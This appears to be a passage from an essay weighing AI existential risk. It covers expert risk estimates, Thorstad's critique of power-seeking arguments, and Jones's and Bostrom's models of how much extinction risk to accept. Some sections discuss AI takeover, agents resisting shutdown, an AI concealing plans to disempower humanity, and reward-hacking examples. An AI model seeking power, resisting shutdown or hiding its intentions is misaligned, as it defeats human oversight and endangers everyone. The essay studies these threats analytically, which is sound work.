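In the slow scenario AI remains a capable assistant, and in the rapid one it matches or surpasses the best humans at mental and physical work. These figures could be higher or lower than the existential risk, because they include a disaster that killed a billion people even if humanity recovered fully, but leave out a takeover that left everyone alive and powerless.

Other surveys use a much lower threshold for "catastrophe." The 272 experts in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) thought that 18 of 24 AI risks each had more than a 10% chance of causing a catastrophic outcome within five years. But the examples of such an outcome were a million deaths or $100 billion in losses, neither of which would come close to ending humanity's future.

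Klainerman's *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) collects several much higher figures from current and former researchers at AI companies. Evan Hubinger of Anthropic puts the chance of extinction within ten years above 10%. Geoffrey Irving, formerly of Google DeepMind and OpenAI, says about 50% without giving a date. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly says 70% within three years if there is no regulation or coordinated slowdown. These estimates have different deadlines and conditions, so averaging them would be meaningless. The computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton called 10% within a decade "not an unreasonable estimate", but International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* (2026) also quotes him as saying that nobody knows how to estimate the chance.

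Language models' estimates of existential risk from AI vary much less than people's. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) asked 241 models the AI Impacts question. Their median answer was 10%, and most answers were between 3.5% and 15.8%. This similarity is poor evidence that 10% is right, because the models learned from overlapping collections of human writing that probably included earlier estimates.

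### Whether AI systems would seek power

None of these numbers comes from observed frequencies, so their reliability depends heavily on the arguments behind them. Fears of an AI takeover rest largely on the idea that power helps with almost any goal. Thorstad (2026) argues in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* that defenders of this idea have established much less than they need.

He separates three claims: that power would be useful to most agents, that they would pursue it, and that they would pursue it far enough to cause an existential catastrophe. Money would help him achieve many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law. To support fears of a takeover, an argument has to show that AIs would care so little about such things that they would disempower humanity to achieve their goals.

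An AI with slightly wrong goals might do nothing worse than care too much about people drinking green tea. Researchers have found worse errors in training. One program that earned rewards when fewer dry tomato plants were visible learned to put a bucket over its head. Another learned to collect keys instead of opening the chests they were for. Thorstad thinks we can learn little from such simple systems about AIs that understand human language and morality. When he asked the language model GPT-4o whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up cancer research, it said no and gave sensible moral reasons.

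This is weak evidence of how a system will behave. A system can know which answer people want without caring about the reasons for it, and Thorstad himself says that an AI planning to disempower humanity would be unlikely to announce it.

He also examines a mathematical argument by Alexander Turner and colleagues. In their model, an agent has only one possible future if it is shut down, but many if it stays on. They prove that if rewards are shuffled among the possible states, at least as many arrangements favour keeping options open as favour shutting down. They infer that most agents would tend to resist being switched off, and conjecture that such agents would also gather resources at other agents' expense.

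Thorstad replies by imagining Dreamland, a large network of harmless states, such as counting sheep, that an agent can never leave once it enters. If Dreamland offered enough states, the same theorem would imply that most agents tend to go there. Developers could then make AI safe by telling it about Dreamland. If a clever AI would not be fooled by this, then counting its options is a poor way to predict what it will do. The number of possible bad goals also doesn't show that training is likely to produce one. There are many ways to harm an old woman who needs help crossing the road, but adding more would not make a decent person more likely to harm her.

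These are good objections to the claim that almost any advanced AI would seek to dominate humanity, but there might be a catastrophe even if that claim is false. In the version of the argument that Thorstad takes from Joe Carlsmith, the claim is only that some badly aligned systems would seek power. If companies deploy thousands of systems, a single dangerous one might be enough. Even if no AI sought power, people could use an obedient one to design a virus or entrench a dictatorship.

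Thorstad argues that the political attention AI risk now receives requires a correspondingly strong argument, and that doubts about the risk make poverty, global health and climate change relatively more attractive causes, but he gives no probability of his own. Someone he convinced might lower their estimate of the risk from 10% to 0.1%, the figure that Greaves and MacAskill already use. A pause that removed a tenth of the risk would then have a one in 10,000 chance of preventing a catastrophe. The risk of an AI catastrophe would have to be only one in 100,000 for that chance to fall to the cyclist's one in a million.

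## Weighing AI risk for people alive today

A pause with a one in 10,000 chance of preventing human extinction would save 800,000 of today's eight billion people in expectation. That is a large benefit even if we give no weight to future generations. But about 170,000 people die every day, as Bostrom notes in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*. If advanced AI could prevent those deaths, a pause that delayed it by five days would lead to more deaths than it prevented. On the person-affecting view, the case for caution therefore depends on how much AI would do for the people who survived its arrival.

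### Risking extinction for economic growth

In *The A.I. Dilemma* (Jones, 2023), the Stanford economist Charles Jones imagines an AI that raises economic growth to 10% a year but has a 1% chance of killing everyone each year it runs. People can switch it off at any time and must decide how long to run it. Jones made up the 1% figure. He chose a growth rate five times the American average of the past 150 years to give AI the benefit of the doubt.

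The answer depends partly on how much people value life compared with consumption. Economists measure this with the value of a statistical life, the total a population would pay for small reductions in the risk of death that together save one life on average. If 100,000 people would each pay $100 to avoid a one in 100,000 chance of dying, the value is $10 million, roughly the figure US government agencies use. Jones divides the $10 million by the 40 years a typical 40-year-old has left, which makes a year of life worth $250,000, about six times what the average American consumes in a year.

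Running the AI for one more year raises consumption by 10%, which is worth 0.1 years of consumption for every year that people live afterwards. It also brings a 1% chance of losing all those years. If a year of life is worth six years of consumption, the expected loss is 0.01 × 6 = 0.06 years of consumption for each year. The gain is larger, so people should switch the AI on. But as they get richer, they have more to lose by dying. They should switch it off once a year of life is worth ten years of consumption, when the gain and the loss are equal.

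In symbols, running the AI for *T* years multiplies consumption by *c* = e^(*gT*) and leaves a chance of survival of e^(−*δT*), where *g* is the growth rate and *δ* the yearly risk. If *u*(*c*) is the welfare of a person who consumes *c*, expected welfare is proportional to e^(−*δT*) × *u*(*c*). It is highest when

*u*(*c*) / (*c* × *u*′(*c*)) = *g*/*δ*.

The left side is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. Population size cancels out, and so does the discount rate, because Jones assumes for simplicity that all the growth and all the risk arrive at once. Counting future generations therefore makes no difference in this model.

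The result depends heavily on diminishing marginal utility, meaning each further gain in income adds less welfare than the one before. Jones measures how quickly these gains shrink with a curvature parameter, *γ*. When *γ* is 1, utility is logarithmic, and every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of welfare. If today's consumption is 1, then *u* = 6 + ln *c*, and a year of life is worth ten years of consumption when ln *c* = 4, which makes people 55 times richer than today. Getting there takes 40 years, and the chance of extinction along the way is 1 − e^(−0.4), or about one in three.

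When *γ* is 2, *u* = 7 − 1/*c*, and a year of life is worth 7*c* − 1 years of consumption. This value reaches ten when people are only 57% richer than today, so they should switch the AI off after about 4.5 years, having accepted a 4% risk of extinction. When *γ* is 3, they should switch it off after 2.4 years, having accepted a 2% risk.

The difference is so large because welfare has an upper limit when *γ* is above 1. In the second case, welfare is 6 today and can never exceed 7, so even infinite wealth would make life only a sixth better. Jones (2025) gives the example of a fourth flat-screen television, which nobody needs. He also wonders whether entrepreneurs are unusually willing to take risks, which would put them closer to the logarithmic case.

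If the yearly risk is 2% instead of 1%, people should never switch the AI on, for any of these values of *γ*. At 2%, the growth is worth the risk only if a year of life is worth less than five years of consumption, but a year of life is already worth six.

The acceptable risk also differs between rich and poor. With *γ* at 2, a person who consumes half the average should accept a yearly risk of up to 4% for 10% growth. A person with average consumption should accept up to 1.7%, and one with twice the average less than 0.8%.

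In Jones's first model, the economy stops growing when the AI is off. *'The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk'* (Houlden, 2024), a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, instead assumes that ordinary growth of 2% a year continues. In one case with nearly logarithmic utility, the best length of time to run the AI then falls from 37 years to 15.

He also considers a six-month pause before people switch on an AI that brings 30% growth at a yearly risk of 1%. Safety work during the pause reduces that risk by a twentieth or a tenth. The pause raises welfare only if marginal utility diminishes slowly, and even then only with a low discount rate or the larger reduction in risk. More cautious people, with a *γ* of 2, benefit less from the pause because they would run this AI for only about five years, too short a time for a slightly safer version to help them much.

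### When AI also lengthens lives

In Jones's second model, AI can improve health. People decide once, and permanently, whether to adopt AI, and they face all of the extinction risk when they adopt it. Without AI, consumption grows by 2% a year and 1% of people die each year, which gives a life expectancy of 100 years. The table shows the highest extinction risk at which adopting AI still raises expected welfare.

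| Curvature (*γ*) | 10% growth | 10% growth and half the mortality | Infinite wealth | Infinite wealth and half the mortality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 57% | 93% | 95% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% | 30% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 27% |

With a *γ* of 2 or 3, halving mortality raises the acceptable risk far more than infinite wealth does. This is because extra income has diminishing marginal utility, while extra years of life are in the same units as the years lost to extinction. Someone who would otherwise die of cancer has as much reason to fear cancer as AI, and should care only about their total risk of death.

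Suppose the median AI researcher's 10% estimate were entirely a risk of extinction. Even leaving aside the far future, that would be twice the risk people with a *γ* of 2 should accept for growth alone, but only about a third of what they should accept if AI also doubled their life expectancy.

Jones's second model includes people born later, at a discount, but its equation is the same for a population that has no descendants and discounts its own future at 1% a year. The table therefore also fits the person-affecting view. If people alive today did not discount their future at all, the thresholds for a *γ* of 2 would be 3.5% with growth alone and 52% with mortality halved.

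Jones finds that giving more weight to future generations can raise or lower the acceptable risk. With infinite wealth and a *γ* of 2, a lower discount rate reduces the acceptable risk from 7.1% to 3.1% if AI leaves mortality unchanged, because there is more to lose. If AI halves mortality, the same change raises the acceptable risk from 30% to 91%, because every later generation would live longer too. The 91% figure partly reflects faster population growth, since Jones holds the birth rate constant while fewer people die. In his simpler example, with a fixed number of births, a utilitarian would accept a risk of up to 50% to double everyone's lifespan.

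He also points out a limit of the whole approach, which treats a 10% chance of human extinction and a disaster certain to kill a tenth of the population as equally bad because each person's risk of dying is the same. Many people think extinction is worse, and they would accept less risk than the table suggests.

### Bostrom's comparison with surgery

Bostrom assumes a much larger medical benefit than Jones does. He compares building superintelligence to operating on a patient with severe heart disease, who may die during surgery but will probably die soon without it. He thinks this is a better analogy than Russian roulette, because people will die anyway if they never build superintelligence.

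In his simplest model, people either launch superintelligence now or never launch it. Without it, they have an average of 40 years left. With it, they stop ageing and keep the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, which gives them a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If the launch has a probability *x* of killing everyone, it raises life expectancy when

(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40,

which is true as long as *x* is below about 97%. If superintelligence added only 20 years, the limit would be 33%.

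Bostrom's result is so much higher than Jones's partly because Bostrom assumes longer lives and partly because he counts every year equally, however distant. With a *γ* of 2, raising life expectancy from 200 years to 1,400 raises Jones's threshold from 29% to about 50%. If people also don't discount the future, the threshold rises to 93%.

### How long to wait

The simple model leaves out the option of waiting for AI to become safer. Bostrom adds this option in a model where safety research reduces the risk over time, while about 2.5% of people die each year before the launch. Waiting another year is worthwhile if it cuts the risk from AI by more than about 2.5 percentage points multiplied by the chance that a launch would succeed. The threshold depends on that chance because people who die while waiting miss out on a long life only if the launch would have worked.

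If *p* is the risk today, *r* the continuous rate at which research reduces it, and *m*₀ and *m*₁ the yearly death rates before and after a successful launch, the best wait is

(1/*r*) × ln[*p*(*m*₀ + *r*) / (*m*₀ − *m*₁)],

or no wait at all if this is negative. Suppose the risk starts at 50%. If research removes 1% of the remaining risk each year, people should launch at once, because waiting achieves so little. They should wait about nine years if research removes 10% a year, and about four if it removes half.

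Bostrom then adds three complications. First, he discounts later years at 3% a year, so a life of 1,400 years is worth less than twice as much as a life of 40. Next, he assumes that life after a successful launch is twice as good as life today. Finally, he applies diminishing marginal utility to years of life, so ten more years are worth more to someone with 30 years left than to someone with 1,390. The table applies his formulas to a case in which research removes a tenth of the remaining risk each year.

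| Version of the model | Highest risk at which launching now is better than never launching | Best wait if the risk is 20% | Best wait if the risk is 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| All years count equally | 97% | 8 months | 9.4 years |
| Discounting at 3% a year | 44% | 2.6 years | 11.3 years |
| Life after launch also twice as good | 72% | none | 6.7 years |
| Diminishing marginal utility as well | 61% | about 1 year | about 8.4 years |

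Discounting cuts the 97% limit by more than half, but it changes the best waiting time by only about two years. People who discount the future care less about living for centuries and more about surviving the launch, so they wait a little longer. Discounting can also shorten the wait if life after the launch would be far better than life today, because impatient people want the improvement sooner.

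In all four versions, people who start with a 50% risk should launch while the chance that everyone dies is still 15% to 25%. By then, research is removing only about two or three percentage points of risk a year, which no longer makes up for the deaths and lost benefits of waiting.

The adjustment for diminishing marginal utility is quite mild. Bostrom takes his curvature of 0.26 from research in health economics, and notes that few people would toss a coin to decide between doubling their remaining lifespan and dying at once. But even with this curvature, people should accept up to a 40% risk of immediate death to double their discounted years of life. This curvature may describe choices about ordinary lifespans well, but nobody has faced a choice about living for 1,400 years.

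### Why Bostrom would hurry and then pause

Bostrom's advice to reach the necessary capability quickly and then pause before full deployment follows from the same comparison. In the earlier invented example, an early one-year pause cut a 10% risk by 0.7 percentage points, and a late one cut it by 5 points. A year of waiting is as bad for people alive today as about 2.2 points of added risk. On these numbers, it would be best for them if development moved quickly through the early stage and paused for about a year and a half in the later one.

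Bostrom divides the time after developers have a system capable of superintelligence into four stages. Safety research moves very quickly for weeks or months, stays fast for about another year, returns to roughly its earlier pace for several years, and then becomes very slow. In most of his scenarios, the best pause lasts between a few months and a few years. In some, developers should also speed up before they have such a system, so that the period of fast safety research starts sooner.

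The best launch date differs from person to person. If the initial risk is 30% and research removes a tenth of the remaining risk each year, someone who can expect to live ten more years and counts all years equally should want an immediate launch. Someone with 60 years left should want to wait about eight years. Bostrom expects people who are old, sick or poor to benefit from an earlier launch, so giving priority to the worst off would shorten the wait. Poorer people are also more willing to take the risk in Jones's model, though for a different reason, since they gain more from growth.

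### Consent and humanity's survival

Surgeons normally need the patient's consent, and Häggström argues that building superintelligence should likewise require informed consent from at least a solid majority of the world's population. He accepts that requiring everyone's consent would amount to a ban. He complains that Bostrom doesn't mention consent at all, and calls the omission elitist.

A ban also affects people who never agreed to it, including dying patients who would gladly take the chance. But most people see a moral difference between killing someone and failing to provide a cure that nobody has invented yet. The operation would also kill people who had refused it. Bostrom's calculations show which choice would give people longer or better lives on average, but they don't give a company the right to make that choice for them.

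Häggström also doubts that Bostrom is measuring what people want. He expects that the average person would not accept even a 1% chance of dying in an AI catastrophe in 2030 in return for living to 1,000. He considers it unacceptably paternalistic to dismiss that preference by saying people misunderstand their own interests, when the result may be everyone's death.

People may also care about others as much as about themselves. Bostrom considers this and thinks such wishes roughly cancel out, since grandparents might accept a later launch for their grandchildren's sake, while young people might want an earlier one for their parents. But his argument covers only affection between people who are already alive, not the wish to have children later or for humanity to continue after everyone now living has died. Extinction would frustrate those wishes, and there is nothing on the other side to offset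 them.

How much this omission matters depends on discounting. Suppose people value humanity's survival as much as all the years they expect to have left without AI, and that humanity would certainly survive if nobody launched superintelligence. If all years count equally, the limit in the simple model falls only from 97% to 94%, because 1,400 years of their own lives still outweigh everything else. With a 3% discount rate, the limit falls from 44% to 28%.

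Bostrom acknowledges in a footnote that people may have preferences about future generations, and he presents his approach as one of several ways to look at the problem. Häggström calls this a deniability clause because it lets Bostrom disown reckless conclusions as mere results of the person-affecting view. This criticism is too harsh on the method, since philosophers routinely work out what a single moral view implies. It is fairer when applied to the slogan "swift to harbor, slow to berth", which sounds like practical advice to people who care about their descendants as well as themselves.

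### Doubts about the medicine

Bostrom calls his figure of 1,400 years conservative, since superintelligence might also prevent many accidents and infections. The larger uncertainty is whether it would stop ageing at all, and whether people alive today would get the treatment in time. If a successful launch had only a 10% chance of leading to these treatments, and otherwise left people with 40 years, average life expectancy after a launch would be 176 years. The highest acceptable risk in the simple model would then be 77%, or about 7% with 3% discounting as well. The original argument supports accepting almost any risk, but with these two fairly ordinary doubts, the 10% that the median AI researcher gives would be too high unless AI also made life better in other ways.

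If only a tenth of the population received the treatment and everyone else lived as before, the average would again be 176 years, but nine people in ten would risk their lives without benefiting. Bostrom says the risk in his model can also represent the expected share of people a launch would kill. Under the simple model, a launch that killed 96% of humanity would therefore be acceptable if the remaining 4% lived for 1,400 years.

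Medicine might also improve without superintelligence. Bostrom imagines people becoming confident that age-related decline will fall by 90% within five years. They could then wait 50 years for AI to become safe, with a lower risk of dying than they would face in ten years of waiting today. He considers this scenario more plausible if superintelligence is several decades away, but he gives no probability. A government that took his argument seriously would have a strong reason to fund research on ageing, since success would greatly reduce deaths during a long delay.

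Some people may not want to live for centuries. On what Bostrom calls the "full cup" view, dying before about 70 is a misfortune but living much longer adds little. Younger people would then have a lot to lose from an early launch and less to gain, so it would be best to wait much longer. Bostrom thinks people find this view attractive because old age now brings illness and loneliness. He cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over, in which more than two-thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year in exchange for excellent health. If sick people in their eighties value their remaining time this much, healthy ones would probably value it at least as much, but the study gives little evidence of how people would value an 800th year.

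The models also assume that nothing worse than death can happen. Bostrom thinks people could accept an even higher risk of a misaligned superintelligence, because some of them might survive it. But a medical breakthrough would make it possible to prolong bad lives as well as good ones. If a failed launch left everyone in misery for 1,400 years, and this were as bad as a successful launch would be good, the highest acceptable risk in the simple model would fall from 97% to 49%.

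### The price of a year's delay

The cut in risk needed to justify a year of delay is far larger for people alive today than on the impersonal view. The figures below assume a low initial risk, and the two middle rows use Jones's second model with a *γ* of 2.

| Assumptions | Cut in risk that pays for one year of delay |
|---|---|
| Impersonal view, a billion years ahead | 0.0000001 percentage points |
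| People alive today, AI brings only faster growth | about 0.2 points |
| People alive today, AI also halves mortality | about 0.6 points |
| People alive today, AI extends life expectancy to 1,400 years, no discounting | about 2.4 points |

If AI brought only growth, the extra year or two that Amodei asked for in September would have to reduce the risk by 0.2 to 0.4 percentage points, which seems achievable if the risk is anywhere near 10%. If AI let people live for 1,400 years, the extra time would have to reduce the risk by 2.4 to 5 points.

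A long pause is much harder to defend on that last assumption. Suppose the risk is 10% and a ten-year pause would eliminate it. Launching now would give people an average of 1,260 more years, while waiting would give them about 1,100, because more than a fifth of them would die before the launch.

If AI would bring only faster growth, however, people with a *γ* of 2 should refuse to launch at any risk above 4.9%. At a risk of 10%, they lose nothing by delaying, since they are better off without AI until it becomes safer. Someone who cares only about existing people but doubts that AI will greatly extend life can therefore support a pause as firmly as a longtermist does.

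### Paying for safety without delay

Spending on AI safety need not delay new medicines. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, assumes that companies will develop AI anyway and asks how much people should pay to make it safer. At $10 million per statistical life, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 a person, which is more than annual US GDP per person. Jones compares this with the Covid-19 pandemic, when the United States gave up about 4% of GDP in response to a mortality risk of around 0.3%. He concedes that the comparison has many limitations and that 4% was not necessarily the right amount.

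His baseline is a 1% risk of extinction over the next decade, half of which spending cannot remove. Spending a year's GDP would eliminate half of the rest. On these assumptions, he calculates that the country should spend 15.8% of GDP a year for ten years, which would lower the risk from 1% to 0.67%.

When he varies one assumption at a time, the best share of GDP to spend ranges from 5.9%, if money can remove only a fifth of the risk, to 29.5%, if people also care about one future generation as large as the present one. The highest share that ignores future generations is 23.2%, for a risk of 2%. In ten million simulations with randomly chosen assumptions, the best share averages 8.1%. It is at least 1% in 65% of the simulations and zero in 33%.

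The best amount to spend is zero when the risk is very small or money does little to reduce it. In Jones's baseline, this happens if the risk is 0.1%, the figure that Greaves and MacAskill use, or if spending is a fifth as effective as the baseline assumes.

The baseline figures in this March 2025 draft are hard to reconcile with a value of $10 million per life. Spending 15.8% of GDP for ten years would cost the average American about $134,000, but lowering their risk of death by a third of a percentage point is worth about $33,000 to them. The model appears to count the benefits of ten years of spending but the cost of only one. With the full cost included, the first dollar spent in the baseline buys about 40 cents' worth of safety, and the best amount to spend is zero.

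Stanford GSB (2026) reports Jones's view that the United States should spend at least 1% of GDP, or more than $310 billion a year, on reducing AI risk. That could be right, but only if the spending reduces the risk more effectively than he assumes in his baseline.

Greaves and MacAskill estimate that the first $1 billion of spending removes about 900 times as large a share of the risk as it does in Jones's baseline. If the catastrophe is extinction, the spending lowers everyone's risk of death by one in 100,000. That is worth $100 to each American, or about $34 billion for the whole country. The US government should therefore spend the first $1 billion even if it counted only the benefits to living Americans and the estimate were 30 times too high.

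Shulman and Thornley, who thought the longtermist argument went too far, make a similar case for preventing catastrophes in general. As Jones summarises their chapter, standard cost-benefit analysis can justify spending large amounts to reduce existential risk without giving any weight to future generations. This approach has a political advantage because governments already use it for road safety and pollution, and voters don't have to accept any view about people who may never exist. It also limits how much spending can be justified, since the benefit to a country's living citizens can't exceed the value of their lives.

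Governments may still spend too little because each can leave the expense to others. Companies may too, because they would bear only a small part of the harm from a catastrophe. Jones suggests that a tax on the specialised chips used for AI could pay for safety research.

The prospect of much longer lives weakens the case for delay more than any other consideration, but it also makes this kind of spending more valuable. Cutting the risk of extinction by one in 100,000 adds about three and a half hours to the life expectancy of someone with 40 years left, and about five days for someone with 1,400 years left.

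## How risks and benefits of dangerous technologies are usually judged

Jones and Bostrom estimate AI's danger and benefits separately and then compare them, but most people let their opinion of a technology's benefits affect how dangerous they think it is. They also object to some dangers far more than to others that kill just as many people. Regulators are more systematic, but they often set a limit on the danger without calculating the benefits, and they rarely consider human extinction.

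### Risks people take and risks they would accept

In 1969 the engineer Chauncey Starr tried to estimate how much risk society accepts by looking at the risks people already live with. He assumed that society had reached, by trial and error, an "essentially optimum" balance between the dangers and benefits of each technology. For activities such as skiing, flying and generating electricity, he compared deaths per hour of exposure with a rough money value for the benefit to each person.

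Starr found that, for the same benefit, people accepted about 1,000 times as much risk from activities they chose as from ones they could not avoid. The accepted risk also rose roughly with the cube of the benefit, so people might accept eight times the danger from a technology that was twice as useful. He judged nuclear power against the record of conventional power stations, which he estimated at four deaths a year for every million kilowatts.

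AI developers choose to take the risks of their work, but nearly everyone else is exposed to them without choosing to be, like people who live next to a power station. If Starr's ratio applied to AI, a danger that developers would barely accept for themselves would be 1,000 times too high for the public. But his method needs a long record of risks that people have tolerated, and there is no such record for extinction. People may also put up with a danger because they have never heard of it or have no alternative.

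In *How safe is safe enough*, Fischhoff, Slovic and colleagues (1978) asked 76 members of the League of Women Voters, an American civic organisation, to judge the risks and benefits of 30 activities and technologies and to say how much risk would be acceptable. The members thought most of the current risks were too high, which contradicts Starr's assumption that society had already found the right balance. Their judgements of current risk had little relation to their judgements of benefit, but they would accept more risk from activities they thought more beneficial.

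The 76 participants in the original study all came from one organisation, so they could not represent a country. Researchers repeated the study almost 40 years later with a more varied group of Americans and found nearly the same ranking of risks.

### Dread and unfamiliarity

The psychologist Paul Slovic, who worked on the 1978 study, reviewed this research in *Perception of Risk* (1987). People had rated 81 hazards on 18 characteristics, and two broad dimensions accounted for much of the variation. One was dread, which was high for hazards that seemed uncontrollable, fatal, involuntary and able to kill many people at once. The other was unfamiliarity, which was high for hazards that were new, invisible or slow to show their effects. The more people dreaded a hazard, the more strictly they wanted the government to regulate it.

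Nuclear power scored high on both dimensions. League members and students both ranked it the riskiest of the 30 activities, while a group of risk experts ranked it 20th. The experts' rankings closely followed estimates of how many people each activity killed in a year.

An AI catastrophe would also be new, uncontrollable and deadly to people who never agreed to the risk. Many people might therefore want strict limits on AI even if they thought a catastrophe very unlikely. *Risk within reason* treats this kind of reaction as a flaw, arguing that societies worry too much about vivid but improbable risks and about new technologies whose risks are hard to estimate, and do too little about the risks from cars and diet.

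That criticism is fair when good statistics exist, as they do for cars. It is weaker for extinction, because there would be no deaths to count until it happened. Some qualities that people dread, such as the possibility of killing everyone at once, are also good reasons for concern. But dread is much less useful for telling a one in ten chance from a one in a billion chance, and the case for a pause may depend on that difference.

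### Why people who see benefits see less risk

Ali Alhakami and Slovic found in 1994 that people who thought a technology was highly beneficial usually thought its risks were low, and vice versa. They linked this pattern to people's general feeling about the technology. For example, someone who likes nuclear power rates it as both safe and useful. In reality, one might expect the dangerous technologies that remain in use to be especially useful, because those that are both dangerous and useless tend to disappear.

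Melissa Finucane, Alhakami, Slovic and Stephen Johnson tested this explanation in an experiment published in 2000. They gave students short texts about nuclear power, natural gas or food preservatives. Each text described only the risks or only the benefits, as either high or low. Students told that the benefits were high tended to lower their estimate of the risk, and those told that the risk was low tended to raise their estimate of the benefits.

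Some of these changes could be sensible guesses, since a well-run industry might be both safe and useful. But in another of their experiments, people linked low risk with high benefit more strongly when they had to answer quickly. That fits what psychologists call the affect heuristic, in which people rely on a general feeling when they have no time to analyse.

The effect is a problem for anyone weighing AI's benefits against its dangers. If a person learns that AI may cure cancer and for that reason alone lowers their estimate of the chance that it kills everyone, they have counted the cure twice, once as a benefit and again as a reduction in risk. The reverse happens when a frightening story about AI makes someone doubt that it could improve medicine.

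### How people rate AI

In *Mapping Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence*, Brauner, Glawe and colleagues (2024) asked 1,100 people in Germany about 71 short statements describing what AI might do within ten years. The sample was representative of the population in age, gender, education and other respects. Each person rated 15 statements chosen at random, so each statement received about 230 sets of ratings. People judged how likely each statement was to come true, how risky and how useful the outcome would be, and whether it would be good or bad overall. The researchers converted the answers to scales from −100 to +100.

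The average was +35 for risk, −5 for usefulness and −20 for overall value. These averages depend on the choice of statements, which included many unpleasant ones, so the relationships between the ratings are more informative. Statements that people considered riskier also seemed less useful to them, with a correlation of −0.52. The correlation was −0.64 across people rather than statements, so those who saw more risk in AI generally also saw less benefit.

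A regression estimates how much each rating contributes to overall value when the other stays the same. Perceived benefit had a standardised weight of +0.67 and perceived risk −0.49 (the abstract gives +0.71 and −0.50). Together they accounted for 96.5% of the variation in overall value between the statements. Brauner and colleagues infer that demonstrating AI's benefits is the key to improving attitudes towards it.

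The data don't fully support that advice, because people gave all the ratings at the same time. A fit of 96.5% is so close that the ratings may largely express one underlying feeling, as the affect heuristic predicts. Finucane's experiment is better evidence that information about benefits changes what people think, but it also suggests that such information would make them feel safer even if it contained nothing about safety.

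Likelihood had no significant correlation with perceived risk or overall value, whereas in an expected-value calculation a danger that is twice as likely counts twice as much.

People gave "AI destroys humanity" a risk score of only +42, about the same as AI deciding who gets an important loan, and 27 other statements scored higher. This is probably not just because they considered extinction unlikely. When asked to assume that the statement had come true and rate its overall value, they rated the destruction of humanity at −43, compared with −66 for criminals misusing AI. These ratings seem to reflect quick reactions to phrases, and Brauner and colleagues say that their method captures such judgements rather than careful ones.

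A second paper, *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public* (Brauner, Glawe and colleagues, 2025), compared the same answers with those of 119 academic AI experts. On average, the experts saw less risk (+19) and more benefit (+15). Their views of risk and benefit were also less closely correlated across individuals (−0.30, compared with −0.64 for the public). In a regression across individuals, risk had a weight of −0.20 for the experts and −0.36 for the public, while the weights for benefit were similar (0.62 and 0.70).

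| In ten years, AI ... | Likelihood: public / experts | Risk: public / experts | Overall value: public / experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| destroys humanity | −20 / −76 | +42 / +31 | −43 / −81 |
| can no longer be controlled by humans | +18 / −24 | +57 / +44 | −46 / −51 |
| divides society | +42 / +44 | +47 / +58 | −40 / −78 |
| independently drives cars | +69 / +60 | +36 / −11 | +4 / +50 |

The experts thought the destruction of humanity was much less likely than the public did, but they judged it much worse. The paper's text describes the public as more negative about this statement, but the scores show the opposite. Each expert score comes from only about 25 people, so small differences mean little.

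Brauner and colleagues suggest that familiarity with AI makes experts less sensitive to its risks. People who worry about AI may also be less likely to choose careers in it. The researchers recruited the experts through their own contacts and by emailing authors and conference speakers. Of the 119 experts, 77 were in Germany, so the group may differ from AI researchers elsewhere.

### Costs, limits and precaution

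Government agencies try to make these judgements more consistent by using cost-benefit analysis. An agency multiplies the number of deaths a safety measure would prevent by the value of a statistical life, and approves the measure if the total exceeds its cost.

Other rules set a limit on the risk itself. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) gives examples from several industries. In US aviation, failures that would prevent a plane from flying on and landing safely should have a probability of no more than one in a billion per flight-hour. At that rate, a fleet that flew 100 million hours a year would average one such failure every ten years.

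Behrens and Özcan report in *Establishing AI Risk Thresholds* that US nuclear reactor operators must keep the chance of core damage below one in 10,000 a year, and the chance of a large release of radiation below one in a million. The French limit for reactor failure is one in 100,000, ten times stricter than the American limit for core damage. A country with 100 reactors that only just met that American limit would average one damaged core a century.

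British nuclear regulation combines a limit on risk with a comparison of costs and benefits. A yearly risk of death to a member of the public is unacceptable above one in 10,000 and "broadly acceptable" below one in a million. Between these levels, the operator has to make the risk as low as reasonably practicable, which means adopting every safety measure unless its cost would be "grossly disproportionate" to the benefit. The operator might therefore have to adopt a measure that costs slightly more than the lives it saves are worth, even though it would fail an ordinary cost-benefit test. Critics quoted by Koessler and colleagues say that the rule is vague and discourages innovation.

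Precautionary rules address dangers that nobody can yet measure. The Rio Declaration, which governments adopted at a UN conference in 1992, states that a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible environmental damage. This is a weak version, since it only rules out uncertainty as an excuse for doing nothing. Stronger versions forbid an activity until its supporters have shown that it is safe, much as drug companies have to test a medicine before they can sell it.

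The legal scholar Cass Sunstein objects that the strong version of the precautionary principle forbids every option, because inaction has dangers too. Applied to AI, it would forbid launching a superintelligence that might kill everyone. It would also forbid a long pause, which might lead to permanent stagnation or leave people to die of diseases that AI could have cured. A precautionary rule can avoid this contradiction by covering only the worst outcomes, but then someone has to decide which outcomes count and how likely they must be before the rule applies.

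Numerical risk limits are less objective than they look. Koessler and colleagues found that most regulators seem to have copied their limits from other industries or countries, and that few seem to have based them on a systematic cost-benefit analysis. The acceptable yearly probability of an accident that kills 1,000 people ranges from one in a million to one in 100 billion, depending on the industry and country. This 100,000-fold range supports Cole and Withey (1981), who doubted in *Perspectives on Risk Perceptions* that anyone could identify a single "socially acceptable" level of risk.

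### Could a particle collider destroy the Earth?

Physicists have had to consider whether an experiment might kill everyone. Before Brookhaven National Laboratory in New York started a new particle collider in 2000, four physicists led by Wit Busza reviewed ways it might destroy the planet. The collider might create a black hole, or push empty space into a more stable state that would spread at nearly the speed of light. It might also produce a strangelet, a hypothetical lump of matter that could convert everything it touched into more of itself.

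The physicists had theoretical reasons to rule out all three, as well as evidence from nature. Cosmic rays had been causing similar collisions on the Moon for billions of years without destroying it. Another group, at the European laboratory CERN, used astronomical evidence to calculate that the chance of a strangelet disaster was below one in 50 million. They and others found this reassuring.

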